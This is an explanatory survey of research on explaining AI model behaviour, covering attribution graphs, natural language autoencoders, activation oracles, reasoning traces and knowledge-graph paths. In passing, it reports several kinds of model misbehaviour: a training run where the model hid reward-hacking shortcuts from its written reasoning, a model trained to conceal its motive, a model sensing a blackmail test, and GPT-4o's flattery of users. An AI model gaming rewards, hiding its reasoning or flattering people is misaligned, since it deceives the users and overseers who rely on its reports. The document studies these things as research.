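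In 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software that lets anyone generate attribution graphs for models with public weights and explore them in a browser. Someone must first train the transcoders, which takes an estimated 3,844 hours on a high-end AI chip for a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Reading the graphs also takes skill, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their interface as fairly complex. A trained researcher can sometimes find the key mechanism within ten minutes, but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture.

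### What the diagram leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. They add that even these successful cases cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The largest set of transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku left a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The diagrams represent this error as "error nodes", which influence other features but have no explanation themselves. In one test, a user asked for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly everything in the diagram for the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

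Another gap is that the diagrams show what information attention moved between positions, but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, it correctly picked option B, 1945. The diagram traced the answer to a feature that was active just after the letter B, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The diagrams also omit inactive features by default, although the model may have given an answer because something suppressed a feature that would have prevented it.

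Ameisen and colleagues also tested how closely the substitute resembles the original. For a small 18-layer model, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on about half the prompts when its errors were not corrected. The team had selected prompts that the original got right without being very confident, which makes this a fairly demanding test, but Barez and colleagues caution that results from a small model may not carry over to others. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect in the original model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The substitute and the original also responded fairly similarly one layer after an intervention, but differed more in later layers.

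### The paper and the public summary

Anthropic published a summary for the public on the same day as the two papers. It describes the Dallas experiment clearly, including the switch to Sacramento, but it changes the conclusion. According to the summary, Claude put separate facts together "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". Lindsey and colleagues, however, wrote that the two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning. The shortcut, a direct link from Dallas to Austin, is not quite the same as a memorised sentence, so the company could defend its wording. Most readers would still conclude that the model had used only the two-step reasoning.

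The summary also describes links between features as if they were statements. It says the model activates features representing "Dallas is in Texas" and connects them to the idea that the capital of Texas is Austin. In the paper, one group of features is labelled "Dallas", another is labelled "Texas", and an arrow indicates that the first makes the second more active. The experiments show that the Texas features affect the answer, but not that the model contains anything like the statement "Dallas is in Texas", which can be true or false.

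The summary is more careful about the method's limits. It states that the researchers see only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, that their tools may produce some of what they see, and that analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human effort. But it leaves out the success rate, so readers see impressive examples without learning that most attempts produced nothing comparable. The summary could have included that rate and corrected the Texas example without using technical terms. "Claude got to Austin partly by way of Texas and partly by a more direct link from Dallas" is as easy to read as the original sentence.

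The press simplified the story again. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in a headline that the scientists had discovered that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". The planning was secret only in that nobody could see it in the model's text. In the same article, the Anthropic researcher Joshua Batson described the inside of the model as "just a bunch of numbers".

### Letting language models write the labels

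Expert analysis takes an hour or two per prompt, which is too slow for explaining thousands of answers, so researchers have begun to use language models for the labelling. In *ADAG* (2026), one language model proposes a description of each group of features based on the words in the prompt that influenced the group, and another describes the group's effect on what could come next.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried an even simpler approach on Gemma 2, a small model from Google. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five texts and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini then grouped the descriptions, named the groups and tidied the result. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one.

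The system found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. The middle step was a US state in half the questions and a country in the other half. In two of the three failures, the system missed features that were there, and in the third, the pruned graph had no features for that step. Suppressing the groups the system found generally made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The labels therefore corresponded to something that affected the model's answers.

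Patel and colleagues also compared their system with people on 15 graphs that human researchers had already annotated. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Who formed the groups | Picked the right feature | Picked the right texts |
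|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, from the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

GPT-5 mini did as well as people or better, but the result is narrow. A language model wrote the descriptions for all the groups, including those that people had formed, so the test compared the groupings and not the wording. A language model also did the judging. The scores show that one model can use another's descriptions to sort features and texts, but they do not show whether a human reader would understand the model any better. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues found that the automatic labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

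In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do the whole job of explaining a circuit, including the experiments. They used 84 small circuits for tasks such as counting and sorting. The circuits came from known programs, so each of their 163 parts had a known correct explanation. An agent observed a part at work, proposed what it did, and wrote and ran code to test the proposal.

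The best agent chose the right role from a list of five for 79% of the parts. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. The best result for describing the overall task was 83%, but the agents also saw example inputs and outputs and could have worked out some tasks from those. The agents did worse when they had to describe what a part did in their own words. The best average was 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 means partly correct and 1 means correct.

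The stronger models usually based their proposals on what they had observed. They went wrong more often when testing those proposals, because their plans were incomplete, their code was faulty or they left questions unresolved. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate trial on an ordinary language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the ten parts of a circuit for adding three numbers.

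These failures matter more for the public than for specialists. A specialist can treat a label as a guess and check it, but a member of the public will usually see only the finished sentence, which reads equally well whether or not the test behind it worked. Barez and colleagues similarly complain that researchers across the field often show that their explanations are understandable but pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards explanations that persuade. They also find that circuits typically account for only 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour they are meant to explain, and that papers often present carefully chosen examples without reporting failures.

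### The case for understanding the whole system

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that studying the inside of a model is worth the effort, despite the gaps, because society wants AI systems to be safe and explanations of single decisions can't ensure this. They say that most explainable AI follows a "divide-and-conquer strategy", which matches a particular method to a particular question. An input score or a counterfactual may be a good answer to one question, but a collection of such answers doesn't explain how the system works. Without that understanding, nobody can anticipate what the system will do in untested situations.

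Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heat map could have highlighted the label without explaining why CLIP classified the image by the word rather than the fruit. Researchers found neurons in the network that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and allowed them to predict similar ones. Kästner and Crook point out that the same weakness would be dangerous in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

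Their main case study is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on an image classifier called InceptionV1, especially how it detects curves. The part that does this has more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its procedure in a few sentences. To check their description, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is a more demanding test than suppressing a feature and watching the answer change. But the work covers only a small part of one image classifier, and the Dallas study has no comparable test for a language model.

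Kästner and Crook observe that people often trust a technology because they believe that someone understands it deeply. Research that the public never reads could therefore still support public trust, as long as experts do understand the system, which is a demanding condition. If experts can explain how the system handles only a quarter of the prompts they try, people who trust it because they assume somebody understands it are mistaken, and a polished public summary could make the mistake worse.

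Kästner and Crook do not want to replace other kinds of explanation. They accept that research on a model's internal parts takes more money, time and skill, and that it may be justified only where the stakes are high. They also see an advantage in its slowness, since requiring some understanding of a system's internal parts before it comes into use would give democratic institutions time to react.

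### Is a large model too big to explain?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability rests on a false hope. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. Producing one would mean compressing the model by a factor of a billion. If that were possible, the essay suggests, the model could probably have been built far smaller. Much of its complexity exists to deal with unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation would have to leave out these cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

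The essay compares AI to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. It recommends starting from broad patterns of activity across many neurons. This approach is called representation engineering, and the essay's writer has worked on it.

The essay also cites the field's track record. In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results, including doing worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In an earlier DeepMind study of a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers took months to find the parts involved in one task, and these parts worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly. Barez and colleagues agree that simpler methods often beat sparse autoencoders when researchers already know which concept they are looking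 for, but they still consider autoencoders useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. The essay also counts the failures of saliency maps against mechanistic interpretability, although saliency maps belong to another field and Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from them.

Kästner and Crook had already replied to the objection about size. They argue that researchers do not need to examine every parameter, because the same patterns recur many times in a network and a fairly abstract description may be enough for a given purpose. They also suggest that automation could help with the rest, and that findings about one model may carry over to others. The curve detector supports their claim about recurring patterns, and the work by Patel and colleagues gives some support to their claim about automation.

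The compression argument, like Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes, works well against a short account that claims to explain everything a model does. It does not rule out a short, true account of one answer. For example, "partly by way of Texas" takes up far less than a kilobyte, but it is meant to explain only one of Claude's answers.

Explaining single answers will not satisfy Kästner and Crook, though, because they want to know what a system will do in situations that nobody has tested. The essay's point about unusual cases is hard to dismiss. The diagram for the scrambled malware request failed because the request was unlike ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method would very likely miss computation that matters for safety, and that using it and finding no problem should reassure people only slightly.

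In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) replies to sceptics by comparing neural networks with living things. He argues that networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that biologists have not given up on the harder task. Kästner and Crook make a similar comparison with the brain, arguing that researchers can run any experiment they like on a network and see all of its effects. This is a good reason to expect progress but a weaker reason to expect short explanations, since complete access to a system does not make it simple, and people designed the training procedure but not the mechanisms it produced. Potts accepts that current methods may not deliver the necessary insight and takes the objection as "a call to action".

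Potts disagrees that the research has been useless. For example, he says the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better models of another type. Induction heads are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. He concedes much more on safety. When GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, began to flatter its users to an extreme degree in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, studying the model's circuits played no part. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop being enough.

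## Turning a model's internal states into sentences

Even a good attribution graph takes a trained researcher an hour or more to understand, and someone still has to describe the result in words. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a method that turns a single activation directly into a few lines of English. It trains one language model to write the description and a second to turn the description back into numbers. Anthropic calls the pair a natural language autoencoder.

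### Into English and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) grade each description of a model's activations by whether it contains enough information to recover the original numbers. They use this test because there are no known correct descriptions to compare against.

They start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive the numbers for a word, along with an instruction to describe it. It writes four or five short passages. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only this description and produces a new list of numbers. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the description and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt, training tries to make the average squared error as small as possible:

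$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

Training adjusts the reconstructor according to the size of its errors. The verbalizer produces different descriptions, and training makes the kinds that led to good reconstructions more likely.

To judge the result, the researchers compare this error with that of a lazy method that always guesses the average activation, $\bar{h}$. They call the score the fraction of variance explained:

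$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2\right]}$$

Suppose there were only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Using their average, (0.5, 0.5), to predict each one gives a squared error of 0.5. If the reconstructor turned the description of the first into (0.9, 0.3), the squared error would be $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.1$. If it did equally well on the second, the score would be $1 - 0.1/0.5 = 0.8$. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they lost 20–40% of the variation in converting activations to English and back.

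### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Claude 3.5 Haiku had seemed to plan the rhyme "rabbit" when completing a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same line to the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The description of its activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the next line with "starving rabbit".

The description alone proves little, because a verbalizer that picked up "carrot" and "rhyme" might think of a rabbit by itself. The researchers therefore edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

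$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{mouse}}) - AR(z_{\text{rabbit}})$$

When they added enough of this difference to the model's own activation at the line break, it wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description changed Haiku's rhyme but not Opus's. The experiment is good evidence that "rabbit" in the description corresponded to something that influenced the rhyme, but it doesn't support the rest of the description, which included "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", a line that appears nowhere in the prompt.

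Adding a direction made from the word "mouse" might also simply make a model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but included a background instruction showing that even numbers earned a reward. Opus nearly always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way, odd answers became much more common, even though the edit named no number.

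Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) suggests a weaker reading. The edit may have worked like an extra line in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised, in which case the activation affects the choice but need not be a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

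### What keeps the text readable

The training formula does not require English, so the two copies could settle on a private code in which the verbalizer writes gibberish and the reconstructor decodes it. Some early runs produced garbled text while their scores kept rising. The verbalizer could also copy the prompt, and the reconstructor could recover much of the activation from it.

Two additions keep the text readable. Before the main training, the researchers train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where a text breaks off. This warm start alone typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from the style it has learned. The form of the descriptions therefore comes from Claude's guesses about how a model might think, and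 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

Good English could also contain a hidden code, such as in the order of the passages. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the writing got steadily worse as training went on.

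### How a false description can score well

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can score well by identifying an activation, whether or not it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description that first links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", then explains it as a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the score, and replacing it with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only if the new words changed the rebuilt numbers. Researchers could find out which purpose was right by altering the activation and watching the model's answers, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for California.

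Anthropic's results provide a partial answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that removing a true claim generally damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But the pattern was noisy, and false claims related to the subject helped more than unrelated false ones, as expected if the score rewards closeness to the subject. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, while the reconstructions improved. On this evidence, Šekrst and Geld are right that a better score does not make a description more truthful.

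Many descriptions contain confabulations, which are fluent but false statements. Most of these had some connection to the text the model was processing. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable, so the researchers look for repeated themes and give little weight to a single detail.

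All these checks concern what the model was reading. Anthropic told the public that such errors are "easy to catch by checking against the original text". Claims about the model's reasoning have no original text to check against, and Anthropic acknowledged that they are harder to verify.

### Tests against known answers

Researchers can get round this by studying models in which they have planted a secret. One common test uses a model trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described how such a model's activations differed from the original model's, and recovered the word in most cases. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three such models, given identical text, led to three different answers, which the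 verbalizer cannot have worked out from the text alone.

Anthropic ran a harder version of this test on a model trained to hide the motive behind dozens of strange habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. AI agents investigating the model found the motive 12–15% of the time when they could read the descriptions, and less than 3% of the time without them.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, collected thousands of oddities in models' everyday behaviour that nobody had planted. In one, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, giving the range of a random number as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When an AI investigator renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused it.

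Karvonen and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether changes like this one would alter a model's behaviour. Sometimes it had only the transcript, and sometimes it could also request descriptions of the activations. Neither the descriptions nor two other tools for reading activations improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among changes that did alter the behaviour, only 0.6% of cases included an explicit statement that this part of the prompt caused it.

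This is a serious weakness for public explanation, because people who ask why a system did something want to know the cause. The baseline was demanding, though, because Opus may already have worked out most of what could be known from the transcript. The test also excluded experiments on the activations, such as the mouse edit. Karvonen and colleagues think secret words are easier to find because they are absent from the prompt and so stand out, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt.

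Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the method's best-known successes. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the answer began, which led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. But Opus could guess the cause from a plain account of the behaviour, without the descriptions, both in this case and in three other published ones.

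*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a description of an activation can distinguish the truth from a close but false alternative. The study used one publicly released autoencoder and compared descriptions using that autoencoder's own reconstructor. The reconstructor ranked the verbalizer's description of an activation above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description that differed by one false claim, it ranked the verbalizer's description higher 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the standard error was 6.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

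The study assumed that the verbalizer's original description was true, which the confabulations make doubtful. But the judge could compare each version with the real activation, which no human reader can do. The false claims were also the easiest kind to check, because they were about the content of the conversation.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried rewarding true statements to reduce false claims, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, false claims became rarer, but apparently because the text became vaguer. For example, one source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary verbalizer placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The one trained for accuracy called it an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university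 setting", which is safer but much less informative. Rewarding accuracy only in a short final phase made the claims more accurate with little added vagueness.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that Qwen could usually identify an essay writer's native language, or the period of a book, more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. The descriptions contained information that the model held but did not give when asked. Beyond a certain point in training, though, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind answers to mathematics problems, even while the reconstructions kept improving.

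### Asking an activation a question

Readers can't choose what a verbalizer describes, so its output may not address their questions. Researchers have also trained models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" This format suits the public well because anyone who has used a chatbot knows how to ask a question.

Researchers train an oracle on activations about which they can already answer some questions. For example, they can tell a model at the start of a conversation to discuss quantum mechanics, then train the oracle to detect that subject in the model's activations. The oracle must then extend what it has learned to questions whose answers nobody knows.

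The question itself can distort an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording a question raised or lowered their oracles' scores by as much as 10%. When asked about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up, unrelated story about a memorable brand name. The researchers found these errors harder to recognise than a verbalizer's, because an oracle can build a plausible answer around the question. If they had asked an oracle whether Opus had classified its user as Russian, a "yes" might have been a guess, whereas the verbalizer's output mentioned Russian without any such prompt.

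An oracle can also do badly on a simple question with a known answer. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which an oracle had to predict whether a model was about to answer A or B. The oracle scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that they trained their own oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, and that better training may help.

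### The model's own written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a readable account often exists already. One advantage over a verbalizer's description is that this reasoning can shape the answer, because the program feeds every word of it back into the model. A verbalizer's description comes from a separate model and normally plays no part in the answer.

But the answer does not always depend on the reasoning. Šekrst and Geld describe experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and the model often gave the same answer. In others, a hint in the prompt changed the answer, but the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes tests on activations that could detect a model's final answer while the model was still writing out its reasoning. Stopping at that point shortened the text by up to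 68% with little loss of accuracy. How often the answer could be detected early depended on the difficulty of the task.

Training can make the reasoning even less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any released model. The model was penalized for taking shortcuts, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, and the penalty also applied to its written reasoning.

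| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. If the signs in the solutions are a reasonable measure of how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 by the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning.

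Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem as long as nobody uses them to train the model they describe. Training rewards the verbalizer for accurate reconstruction, so making the model look good doesn't increase its reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may therefore report honestly on a model that would deceive. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that this advantage would weaken if developers began to reward models for activations with harmless-looking descriptions. Developers who wanted reassuring explanations to show customers or regulators would have a reason to do this.

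### Easy to read, hard to check

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer but did not. It never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". That sentence is clearer than any attribution graph, but it reads like a confession by Opus even though another model wrote it.

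Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions by rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. In every case, signs of suspicion in the descriptions became rarer or stayed at the same level. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the activation merely registered that a prompt sounded artificial. Specialists can investigate this disagreement with further experiments, but someone who sees only the sentence in a news report cannot. Šekrst and Geld fear that regulators will treat such sentences as testimony, or their absence as proof of innocence.

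Similarly, if the employer sent the woman rejected by the hiring model a description reading "three years' experience, too little for this role, leaning towards rejection", she would understand it immediately and could check the three years against her CV. But she could not tell from it whether the model had really rejected her for lack of experience.

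## Explaining answers with knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a network of named things joined by named relations. The largest ones, such as the public database Wikidata, hold millions of facts. An explanation from a knowledge graph is easier to check than a description of a model's activations, because it consists of facts about the world.

### From a path to a sentence

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple, made up of two things and the relation between them. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) defines a knowledge graph as $G = (E, R, T)$, where $E$ is the set of things, $R$ the set of relations and $T$ the set of triples. In a drawing of the graph, each thing is a node and each triple is an edge, shown as an arrow from one node to another.

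Suppose a small graph contains four triples:

- (Dallas, is in, Texas)
- (Texas, has capital, Austin)
- (Chicago, is in, Illinois)
- (Illinois, has capital, Springfield)

Someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The program finds the node for Dallas, works out that the question calls for "is in" followed by "has capital", and follows those edges. In symbols, it returns

$$\{\,x : (\text{Dallas}, \text{is in}, y) \in T \text{ and } (y, \text{has capital}, x) \in T \text{ for some } y\,\}$$

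Here $y$ is Texas and $x$ is Austin. The program then puts the names into a sentence template: "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." The same steps lead from Chicago to Springfield, no matter how often "Chicago" and "Illinois" appear together in print.

This explanation is readable, and it is faithful because the program followed those two edges. Anyone with an atlas can check it, and a reader who finds a mistake can point to the triple that needs correcting.

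Longer paths need more care, because a chain of true facts does not always support a conclusion. *ThinkEval* (2025) gives an example where the conclusion is correct: Harry Potter's house is Gryffindor, and Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts, so he studied at Hogwarts. But a school governor might also be connected to Gryffindor without having been a pupil, so someone has to decide which chains of relations justify which conclusions.

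### Two drawings of Dallas, Texas and Austin

The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer also has arrows from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" to "Austin". The two graphs could look almost identical, but their arrows mean different things.

| | Knowledge graph | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" | Dallas is in Texas | The "Dallas" features made the "Texas" features more active |
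| Subject | The world | One model answering one prompt |
| How to check the arrow | Look in an atlas | Suppress the "Dallas" features and see whether the "Texas" features weaken |

An arrow that would be false in a knowledge graph can be correct in an attribution graph, which describes influences inside the model. If a model had mistakenly learned that Dallas is in Oklahoma, its attribution graph could correctly include an arrow from "Dallas" to "Oklahoma". The shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" in Claude's attribution graph also describes such an influence, but it has no matching fact, since Austin is not the capital of Dallas.

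The difference matters most when a company shows a path of facts beside a language model's answer. Even if the facts are true and the answer is correct, the model may not have used those facts to produce it.

### TxGNN: paths between drugs and diseases

Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, tested path explanations on medical professionals. Their system, TxGNN, looks for new uses for existing drugs. It uses a medical knowledge graph of drugs, diseases, genes and other entities, with 123,527 nodes and about 8 million edges. The graph covers 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug.

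TxGNN does not find a drug by following a path. It uses a graph neural network, which gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates the list using those of the node's neighbours. For a disease that researchers know little about, it also borrows from diseases that share many of the same neighbours. If $h_i$ is the finished list for a disease, $h_j$ the list for a drug and $w$ a list of weights for the relation "treats", the predicted likelihood that the drug treats the disease is

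$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_k h_{i,k}\, w_k\, h_{j,k}}}$$

For example, if the lists are (1, 2) for a disease, (2, 0.5) for a drug and (0.5, 1) for the weights, the products add up to 1 + 1 = 2, which gives a likelihood of about 0.88. None of these numbers stands for a named property, so the prediction is as opaque as a language model's.

A second program, the Explainer, supplies the path afterwards. It scores every edge from 0 to 1 for its importance to the predictions, then displays important edges that connect the drug to the disease. To check the scores, Huang and colleagues ran TxGNN on only the edges that scored above 0.5, about 15% of the total. Its accuracy fell only from 0.890 to 0.886, on a measure where 1 is perfect. With only the other 85%, accuracy fell to 0.628. The Explainer had therefore found edges that TxGNN's accuracy depends on. But 15% of this graph is more than a million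 edges, and a displayed path contains only a few, so the test gives less evidence about whether any single path accounts for a prediction.

TxGNN ranked amyl nitrite among its top five drugs for a rare disease in which the body retains too much water. The path linking them ran from the disease to a gene called AVPR2, then to congestive heart failure, then to a gene called NPR1, which the drug targets. The path shows only these connections. The researchers added the explanation that NPR1 helps the body excrete water, so making it more active could offset the faulty AVPR2. Heart failure is associated with both genes, but unlike an arrow in a causal graph, an association does not mean that changing one thing changes the other.

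In the evaluation, five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct. With explanations, their accuracy was 46% higher and their confidence 49% higher, and they spent longer on their decisions. Eleven of the twelve participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable. Eight said they would not rely on the predictions without explanations.

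The gain in accuracy is encouraging but hard to interpret. Someone who accepted every prediction would have been right 75% of the time, so explanations that only made people more trusting would also have raised their scores. Huang and colleagues call the study a pilot and recommend a larger one. All the participants were also experts, and a patient might not be able to judge any step in the path from AVPR2 to amyl nitrite.

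Later work has not settled whether such paths reflect real biological mechanisms. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a critical review, accepts that TxGNN's results support the usefulness of its explanations but finds no "prospective experimental confirmation of the predicted mechanisms". It adds that researchers using another graph system tested selected paths in experiments, and the results agreed with the paths.

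Perdomo-Quinteiro, Guney and Belmonte-Hernández (2026), in *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*, built a system that lists the short paths between a drug and a disease, gives the trained model only a few of them at a time, and picks the path that gives the drug the highest score. The chosen paths closely matched explanations written by human curators, which makes them medically plausible, but a model can reach a sound prediction in a way no curator would recognise. To keep the search manageable, the researchers removed every node with more than 1,000 neighbours, so the paths could not show whether the model had relied on any of those nodes.

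Researchers can now question a knowledge graph in ordinary language. *Conversational Multi-Agentic Network-Driven Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction With ChatDRex* describes a system in which language models choose the analysis and report the result. The evaluation found that the system reported its tools' results faithfully, but did not test whether the drugs it suggested would work.

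### Did the language model use the path?

By itself, a language model answers from what it learned in training. *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026) surveys systems that first retrieve the relevant part of a knowledge graph. The simplest way to use this material is to paste its paths, or chains of linked facts, into the prompt. In *Reliable Reasoning Path* (2025), the prompt lists the paths in order of importance, with an instruction to "use the reasoning paths provided below". The model can still answer without using them, and if its training was enough to answer the question, a correct answer does not show whether it used the paths.

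In *GRACE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the graph but not the question. One example question is which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris. They prepared five versions of the graph for each of 4,028 questions. Each question had four possible answers, including "Insufficient information to answer". The table shows the results for a language model that always received the graph.

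| Change to the graph | Answer that fits the graph | Share of answers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Euro | 60.9% |
| A link in the path removed | Insufficient information | 54.6% |
| Similar things added, such as the French franc as a former currency | Euro | 59.3% |
| Widely connected things added, such as Europe | Euro | 59.9% |
| Euro replaced by French franc | French franc | 42.4% |

A path to the franc is as easy to follow as a path to the euro, so a model that relied only on the graph should have done about equally well on both. The drop from 61% to 42% in the last row suggests that many of the answers depended on memory. Nobody would want a system to give the franc as France's currency, but the test needs a false path because memory and a true path would usually lead to the same answer.

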